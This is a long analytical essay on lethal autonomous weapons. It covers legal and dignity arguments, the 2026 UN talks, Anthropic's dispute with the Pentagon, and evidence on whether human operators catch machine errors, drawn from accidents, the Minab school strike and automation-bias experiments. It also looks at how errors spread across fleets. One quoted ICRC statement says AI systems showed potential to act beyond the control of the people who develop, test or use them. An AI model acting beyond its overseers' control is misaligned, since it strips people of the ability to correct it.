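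Lawyers also disagree about how much of a legal judgement a target profile can capture. The ICRC thinks that numerical values cannot capture judgements about a person's status. McFarland is more open to the idea that a machine could produce lawful results with little intervention. Evidence about performance could narrow this disagreement, but it could not settle what a treaty means.

States disagree about whether they need new law. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to bdnews24 (2026). The ICRC says that existing law imposes strict constraints but does not answer every question, and that states draw different limits from it. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is therefore partly a proposal for new law, so it is not a settled rule. However, existing law does not permit everything a designer might write into the operating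 envelope.

### Reliability and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A person can accept all the planning arguments and still think the software isn't good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model is one component of Palantir's Maven targeting software, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the most capable general-purpose AI models were not yet reliable enough to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

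The Pentagon answered that it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. After Anthropic continued to refuse, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

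The Pentagon's answer addressed who should decide, but did not show that the models were reliable. It has some merit, because a supplier sees little of a military operation and elected governments are supposed to control armed forces. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak assurance when the law sets no fixed level of human intervention and the Pentagon's own policy requires only "appropriate levels" of judgement. If the department really had no interest in such weapons, accepting the restriction would have meant giving up little except the principle that suppliers do not set such terms.

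Anthropic knows its own models' failures better than most outsiders, though it has a reputation to protect. Its warning applies to general-purpose models and has little bearing on a ship's gun that follows fixed rules, or on a Molniya drone that tracks a patch of contrast its pilot has marked.

The reliability argument for human judgement could stop applying if later models passed demanding tests in realistic conditions, but greater capability alone would not be enough. In a November 2026 statement, quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC said concerns had grown during the year as AI systems showed their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

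### The argument from human dignity

If a weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier, the reliability argument would no longer apply and much of the legal argument would weaken, but the argument from human dignity would still apply. Its proponents believe that only a moral agent, somebody who can understand what a death means and answer for causing it, should decide to kill a person. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile has no such understanding. On this view, the person it kills has been wronged even if a careful soldier would have fired at the same moment.

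The ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*, a speech by its president, warns against accepting a world where machines choose who lives and dies. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, a senior ICRC director, has called letting machines target human beings a moral line that nobody may cross. She was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

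Critics can object that war already kills people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew may never see the soldiers its shells hit, and there is little dignity in being killed by someone who hates you. A person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so a moral agent has taken part. And if the machine killed fewer civilians, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the commander in the artillery example chose to fire at a particular place and time, and could have looked first, whereas nobody chooses the particular soldier or moment when an autonomous weapon attacks. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, since a commander who shells a wood for an hour doesn't know who is in it either.

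The objection that more people may die is harder to answer. More data would not resolve the disagreement between people who think dignity should prevail and people who think only the number of deaths matters. The first group must accept that, in some possible war, more people would die because dignity came first, and the second must accept machines that hunt people, so long as the machines make fewer mistakes.

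The dignity argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It applies most clearly to weapons that target people and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down missiles. Tanks and warships are in between, because they are objects with crews. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack them within strict limits, although these attacks can also kill people. The distinction between targeting people and targeting crewed vehicles or ships is easier to defend on legal grounds than on grounds of dignity, because a warship is much easier to identify than a person's intention to surrender.

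### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

#### What states agreed in September 2026

An expert group finished three years of work on 5 September with a non-binding report that all sides accepted. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also contains measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility, according to the chair's account in an automatic transcript of preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

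Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC (2026) had said that the draft paragraph on those last four qualities helps put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

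Even the agreed text can be read as allowing minimal human intervention. In a statement recorded in another automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard. It did not read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, one key paragraph also allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but it shows that a government could accept the text and still intervene little after launching its weapons.

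#### What states agreed in November

The larger question was whether to turn this text into a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting them.

On 21 November, after a week of talks, the convention's review conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). ABC Color named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. Turkey had also said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards such a text. China supported further rule-making under the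 convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone, while Britain stressed preserving the consensus.

The expert group can now draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate does leave it open, but the states that opposed a binding text in November can block one in 2028, and nothing in the outcome suggests they have changed their minds. A binding agreement that includes Russia and the United States therefore looks unlikely within two years.

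Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiations on an instrument. Landmines offer a precedent. States tightened the convention's rules on mines in 1996, but a large majority decided these were still inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty the following year. The number of mine victims has since fallen greatly, though some military powers still refuse to give up the weapon before their rivals do. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set a standard, but it would not legally bind countries that didn't join.

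## Do people at the edge catch the machine's errors?

The legal case for human judgement at the point of use depends on the person who can stop a wrongful strike recognising that it is wrongful. Santoro doubts that they will, and considers a late override least reliable where the stakes are highest. Accidents, experiments and the war with Iran provide some evidence on this. How much that evidence matters depends on how good a person must be at judging strikes for the check to do more good than harm.

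### What a check is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon carries out 1,000 engagements and picks the wrong target in 2 per cent of them. With nobody checking, 20 engagements are wrong and 980 are sound. If a person must approve each engagement, and catches half the errors but wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the sound engagements, 10 errors remain and 49 sound engagements are stopped.

If automation bias cuts the share of errors that people catch to 10 per cent, 18 out of 20 errors remain. The armed force could still truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

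Whether the check is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did with the white van. It does more good than harm if:

cost of a mistaken strike ÷ cost of a missed threat > sound engagements blocked ÷ errors caught

| Person checking | Errors remaining | Sound engagements blocked | Cost ratio above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 | – |
| Catches 50%, blocks 5% | 10 | 49 | 4.9 |
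| Catches 10%, blocks 5% | 18 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Catches 10%, blocks 1% | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Catches 80%, blocks 2% | 4 | 20 | 1.2 |

If a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, a person who catches half the errors is well worth having, but one who catches only a tenth of them and still blocks 5 per cent of sound engagements does more harm than good. For a ship's crew facing missiles, with a missed threat 19 times as bad as a mistaken strike, none of these checks would be worthwhile.

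The calculation treats every blocked engagement as a lost one. If the drone can circle and look again, a block delays a sound strike by only a few minutes, and even a mediocre check may be worthwhile. The check is less useful when the machine is more accurate. With an error rate of 0.2 per cent, a person who catches half the errors and blocks 5 per cent of sound engagements would, in 1,000 engagements, prevent one mistaken strike and stop about 50 sound ones.

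### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

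The criteria were much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight profile matched them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that didn't trigger the cockpit warning, so the airmen never knew it wasn't working. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

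The Patriot crew had little else to go on because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames the shootdown on the short time operators had to veto an attack, but according to the official account the crew launched the missile, so there was a human in the loop.

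The crew acted as the Army had trained them. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the troops as inexperienced, whereas the official summary calls them fully trained. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules.

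If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and so might have corrected its own error. The doctrine of firing early removed that chance, but waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a missile.

Most of the listed British remedies aimed to improve the signals the battery received, not its crew's judgement. The board wanted closer airspace coordination and more research into how the Tornado's IFF fails. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning that would cover every kind of IFF failure. British liaison officers were to follow up on what the Americans did about their own procedures.

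On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Without a comparable account of what that Patriot crew's display showed and how long they had to decide, the case is poor evidence of whether an operator could have caught the error. It does show that the loss of the Tornado was not enough to prevent Patriot missiles from destroying a second friendly aircraft.

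The Tornado inquiry gives considerable support to the design-stage view. The board named eight contributory factors, and people had settled several of them well before that night, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the firing doctrine. Tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft without any help from the crew. But people had time to think when they made these decisions, and they still got them wrong. A data link to headquarters would have given the crew a reasonable chance of noticing the error.

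### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternatives.

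A machine that acted on the Aegis identification would have held its fire, and 290 people would have lived. The Vincennes case therefore supports minimal intervention more directly than the Tornado case does. It also complicates the standard remedy for automation bias, which is to tell crews to trust the machine less. That advice might have saved the Tornado but would have been wrong aboard the Vincennes. Neither crew had both accurate information and a few calm minutes to use it.

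### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigations cannot show how often people catch the machine's errors, because an error caught in time does not cause an accident. Experiments can, but so far they have mostly measured something slightly different.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten decisions with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the picture obscured.

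After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. However, very few participants were experts, with only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answering the questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

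#### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These rates understate the problem because the advice was right in many of the trials. In a separate analysis that covered only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. In both analyses, cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

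The same trials probably overstate algorithm aversion, which appears much more common in them than automation bias. Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, cadets should have received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 trials, yet the study counts 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten. Cadets had answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, so in many of these "rejections" they had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

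Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). The adviser's reputation had more effect: they switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by relying on it. An army's overly optimistic test reports could lead careful officers into the same mistake.

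#### From the survey to the weapon

The experiment gave participants two advantages that operators often lack. They could see the aircraft, and they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator who is asked to approve a weapon's proposed target sees the machine's answer first. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes an experiment closer to that arrangement, in which Mary Cummings had operators supervise Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Those who worked by approving the computer's choices became significantly less accurate when its recommendations were wrong. Sharkey does not say how large the effect was.

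The West Point advice was also wrong about half the time, which should make users suspicious. A weapon that was wrong only 2 per cent of the time would give its operator less reason for doubt. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators at the tactical edge might therefore do worse than the cadets, although they might do better because they would have more training and would know that lives depended on the answer.

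Armed forces can reduce automation bias to some extent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and argued that training, design and organisational processes can all reduce the bias. The West Point result is consistent with that, but it does not prove that the academy's training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

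### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview with a Drop Site News journalist, gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. By any of these counts, the strike was among the worst cases of civilian harm from American operations in decades.

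#### Old records and unread warnings

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images described by Air Force Times show that a wall was built to separate them some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. An official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command nevertheless attacked the school as part of the base, using long outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

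In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site looked different, according to The Decoder, but the note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database planners used to build the strike list. The targeting systems did carry general warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway, for what CNN's sources called "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

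#### What the AI did

Accounts differ on the part AI played in the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

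These accounts may all be correct. A machine can pass on a bad record it didn't create, and people can rely on the machine for a check it was never built to make. Maven reportedly recommended the site as a target, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its report, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials in October planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

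If Bloomberg and CNN are both right, Minab combines the errors of the Tornado and the Vincennes. Staff trusted one system to raise an alarm, but it did not, and commanders overrode warnings from another.

#### How fast people approved targets

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one about every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks treats that interval as the time available for each targeting decision, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly 29 minutes for each target. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, so haste probably did contribute.

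The Pentagon had also removed many of the people whose job was to look for such mistakes. Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had cut about 90 per cent of a civilian-harm programme that once employed around 200 people, according to Straight Arrow News. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts.

#### How far Minab bears on weapons that act alone

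A Tomahawk fired at coordinates does not choose its target, and Maven only advises, so the strike is direct evidence only about decision support.

It does bear on the target information given to any weapon before launch. An autonomous weapon sent to attack that building would also have destroyed the school, though one that searched the area for missile launchers might have found nothing to attack. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so the failure occurred almost entirely at the stage where Santoro and others want people to exercise judgement, and where people had plenty of time. Somebody has to keep the facts behind advance targeting decisions current, as was true of the estimate of hostile vans.

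### People made these mistakes before

A flawed check on a machine should be compared with the decisions people actually make, which are also flawed. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, report an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians died or were injured. It covered forces that tried to follow the law, including those in Afghanistan and the coalition against Islamic State. Commanders caused some of the harm deliberately because they judged that the military gain outweighed it, but the vast majority of cases came from human error. People missed signs that civilians were present, or saw hostile intent in innocent behaviour.

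In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that was on their own no-strike list, even though they carried out legal and policy reviews of every strike. Relying on people without AI clearly doesn't guarantee safety. But the analysis covers only incidents in which the review failed, so it can't show how many bad strikes reviewers stopped, or whether a machine would have made fewer errors with the same targets.

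Devitt and colleagues suggest using machines to catch people's mistakes, for example by recognising protected buildings. War on the Rocks proposes an AI that would continuously challenge targeting recommendations, and Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence after Minab. A second program using the same outdated record would have approved the same target at Minab, so it would have helped only if it had access to new satellite images or the analyst's note.

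### What operators know and how long they have

An operator who sees only the machine's own display can catch only the errors that are visible on it. In the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 engagements, if the display looks exactly as it would for a real target in 16 of them, even a careful operator can catch at most 4. If a second camera or a radio report reveals half of those 16, the maximum rises to 12.

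Semafor reported that the people reviewing the Minab target would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared recent satellite pictures with older ones, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. A more conscientious reviewer looking at the same file would probably have approved the strike too.

Extra time helps an operator make better use of the information available, and sometimes provides more of it. With more time, the Patriot crew would have got better information from their own radar as the Tornado changed course. But extra time is of little use if nothing on the screen will change and the operator has nobody to ask.

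Sharkey wants an operator to be aware of the target area, able to notice changes and actively engaged mentally, with enough time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. The Patriot crew could withhold fire, but had a poor view of the airspace and only a minute to think. By these standards, the known failures all involve poor checks, so they don't show that human checks can't work. This reasoning could become an excuse, since anyone can call a check poor after it has failed. An armed force that wants to rely on it should specify beforehand what information and how much time its operators need, and give very little weight to any check without them.

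Those conditions are hardest to meet at the tactical edge, and Santoro's doubts are convincing where an operator has ten seconds and a screen that shows only the weapon's classification. Where there is a little more time, the West Point experiment suggests an inexpensive improvement, which is to show the operator the raw picture first and reveal the machine's classification only after the operator has made a choice.

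### Whether people would notice a systemic failure

On the design-stage view, operators would stop checking individual strikes and watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This has advantages because monitors can take hours instead of seconds, share the work among several people, and use images collected after a strike.

But people who monitor a system are also prone to automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alert. A supervisor watching a normal-looking dashboard risks an error of omission. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence seem to have made this kind of error. Kahn and colleagues could not test for it because their participants never had the chance to correct anything unprompted. The cadets' fairly good results therefore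 don't show how well they would monitor a system.

Monitors who investigate only a sample of engagements can also be slow to detect a rise in a weapon's error rate. Suppose the rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, and a separate team later investigates one engagement in ten. After 1,000 engagements at the new rate, the team has investigated 100 and should have found about four errors instead of two. But a weapon with the original error rate would produce four or more errors in such a sample about 14 per cent of the time. The team could not yet be confident that the rate had changed, although the weapon would already have made about 40 errors.

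A constant error might be harder to spot than a sudden, severe failure, because a weapon that has misidentified the same kind of vehicle since its first day shows no change in performance. Monitoring works only if somebody independently establishes what the weapon hit, which requires much the same outside information as a good check before the strike. It can limit the harm from a fault that many weapons share, but it comes too late for the people already hit.

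### Trials that would settle the question

Nobody can determine from a few accidents and a survey experiment whether a particular weapon is safer with a person checking it. An armed force could find out by running the same realistic scenarios in four ways:

- the machine acts alone;
- a person decides without the machine's advice;
- a person checks the machine using only its display;
- a person checks the machine with an independent source of information.

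The force would record mistaken strikes, sound engagements that were blocked, and delays for each. It would vary the time available and the number of systems per operator, and would include some scenarios outside the conditions in which it had tested the machine. The participants should include the sergeants and experienced officers who would do the work. Kahn and colleagues also recommend testing teams and people from other ranks and branches, because an operator following orders to trust the system may behave differently from an individual answering a survey.

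Such a trial would have to be fairly large. At an error rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 engagements contain only 20 errors, and if operators caught half of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 72 per cent. Narrowing that range to about ten percentage points either way would take nearly 100 errors, or around 4,800 engagements. The researchers could save time by making the machine fail more often, but operators would then grow suspicious and catch more errors than they would in the field.

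At 86 seconds each, 4,800 engagements would take about 115 hours, or a little under four hours for each of 30 operators. Each combination of time limit and workload would need its own run. Any force planning to spend billions on autonomous systems could afford this. But a trial cannot reproduce the fear of dying within the next minute, which may have mattered more than anything else aboard the Vincennes.

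## How errors spread when no one corrects them

An operator who fails to prevent one wrongful strike may still prevent the next fifty. Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, rests much of his case for human involvement on that possibility in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He accepts that people make mistakes and that a machine may make fewer, but he is concerned with damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before somebody corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the weapon's warhead, how many rounds it carries, how fast it fires, how much ground it covers, and how long the failure lasts.

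Scharre assumes that the weapon performs lawfully in most conditions, which favours supporters of minimal intervention. He wrote at the time that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", so his evidence comes mostly from other machines and industries.

An error can spread in four ways. One weapon can repeat it, many weapons can share it, a network can pass it on as if it were confirmation, and opposing weapons can react to it.

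### One weapon repeats its mistake

Scharre compares several anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and software. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours.

A weapon's software might mistake a civilian radar for an enemy one. Harpy is more likely to encounter such a radar than a weapon that searches a smaller area for less time. But either weapon can destroy only one wrong target, and the crew can then stop launching more. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could keep attacking civilian radars until it ran out. If the drone had to send back a picture and wait for approval before each shot, an operator might wrongly approve the first target but could refuse the rest.

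A drone that attacked the wrong target would not stop by itself, because it would receive no signal that the target was wrong. Scharre notes that the Patriot system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, had no means of recognising what it had done. The people around it recognised the mistakes and halted it.

### Many weapons share a fault

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on any mission. A second army sends out 100 drones that run identical software, and on 1 per cent of missions they meet conditions that make them all attack the wrong target. Both armies average one such error per mission.

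| On a single mission | Independent errors | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that 10 or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Effectively zero | 1% |

The second fleet would probably look safer for a long time. It has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 missions without an error, while the first fleet makes at least one error on nearly two missions in three.

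Real fleets are between these extremes. Even if only a tenth of each drone's risk came from a common fault, the chance of losing the whole fleet at once would still be 1 in 1,000.

Scharre describes how eight US Air Force F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew where the line was, but testers had missed its effect on the software. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on television, and the fault had nothing to do with choosing targets. The case still illustrates how a fleet can share a fault that stays hidden until all the aircraft meet the same conditions.

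Errors can also spread when software that learns from examples is used in a place unlike those it was trained on. ARI points out that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would perform poorly on pictures of Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. If an army moved its drones from one theatre to another, they could all start making the same mistakes on the same day while still reporting high confidence.

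Buying from several suppliers might not help much. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) observes that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data. Adapting a general model to a military task changes only a small part of the network, so different products built on the same model could inherit the same weaknesses, and an enemy who learned to deceive one might then deceive them all. The paper recommends developing several different models for each task and revising them regularly. That would cost more, and models trained on the same pictures could still share blind spots.

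Running different software on each drone would not protect a fleet from a shared outside cause of failure. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, and in 2011 a single tsunami knocked out 12 of them. Fog or jamming could similarly affect 100 drones even if each ran a different program.

### How long a fault lasts

Suppose a fleet carries out 60 engagements an hour, and a fault makes 20 per cent of them go wrong. The damage depends on how quickly somebody stops the fleet:

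number of errors = engagements per hour × share that go wrong × hours until somebody stops the fleet

If somebody stops the fleet after 10 minutes, it has carried out 10 engagements and made 2 errors. After 6 hours, it has carried out 360 engagements and made 72 errors.

Ten minutes gives people very little time to find out what the weapons hit, recognise that the errors have a common cause, decide to halt the fleet, and get the order through. There is an 11 per cent chance that the first 10 engagements include no errors. If a team investigates one strike in ten, it examines six in the first hour and has a 26 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Weapons that have lost their link carry on unless a built-in limit stops them.

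#### Knight Capital

In the best-documented civilian example, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the cause in an order against the firm in October 2013.

A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. Incoming orders on that server triggered an old function that the firm no longer used. The function could not detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades.

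Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem without understanding it, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This triggered the old function on those servers too, so all eight now had the same fault.

Weapons differ from Knight's trading servers in several ways, some of which limit the harm from an error and some of which increase it. Knight's servers could send millions of orders, whereas a drone carries only a few rounds and takes time to reach each target. But Knight had a working connection to every server and could see its market position within minutes, while an army may have no link to its weapons and may wait days to learn what they hit. Exchanges cancelled some of Knight's trades and investors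 rescued the firm, but nobody can undo a strike. Knight also had no enemy trying to make its software fail.

The Knight case is good evidence that a software error can do enormous damage in less than an hour, even with staff present, but it is no guide to how often that would happen with weapons.

### A wrong report that looks like confirmation

Suppose a targeting network recommends striking a white van only after three drones have flagged it as hostile, and each drone wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless vans. If the drones classify vans independently, all three will wrongly flag about 1 harmless van in 8,000, so the network will make about one false recommendation among 9,900 harmless vans. If the second and third drones merely repeat the first drone's report, the network will recommend striking 1 harmless van in 20, or 495 of the 9,900.

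The operator sees three flags whether the reports are independent or copied, and the copying may be hard to spot. Two drones might use the same outdated database, or a report might return through another headquarters without any record of where it started. In Minab, an old record passed from one agency to another and ended up on a strike list. Engineers could reduce the problem by labelling every report with its original sensor and time, and by having the network count reports with the same origin only once.

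A person can sometimes stop a false report before it spreads. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. Petrov thought it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

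Scharre says an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers told it to do. That's true, although they could have included a rule about very small attacks. Petrov knew something about American strategy that the warning system did not take into account, and this kind of outside information makes a human check useful. However, nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to the false alarm. People also remember the case because he judged correctly, so it is weak evidence of how often other officers would.

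### Opposing systems that react to each other

Two systems can each work as designed and still start a fight that neither side wanted. Scharre imagines a force sending an armed autonomous drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis. The drone might attack a genuine enemy target when its commander did not intend to attack anyone. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, the exchange could continue while neither government yet knows what has happened.

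A simple model shows why the strength and speed of each response matter. Suppose every shot provokes an average of r shots in return. If r is less than 1, a single mistaken shot leads to an average total of:

1 ÷ (1 − r) shots

Suppose each shot draws an average of r shots in reply. If r is 0.5, a single shot leads to an average total of two shots, counting the first, and if r is 0.9, the total is ten. If r is 1.1, the exchange tends to grow until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out, and the sixtieth round of replies would average about 300 shots. If each round takes 10 seconds, the two sides reach that point in 10 minutes. If commanders take an hour over each reply, it takes two and a half days, which gives one of them time to telephone the other.

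Real forces do not respond in a fixed ratio, and either side can hold fire. But automatic responses make it more likely that the shooting will escalate before either side decides to stop.

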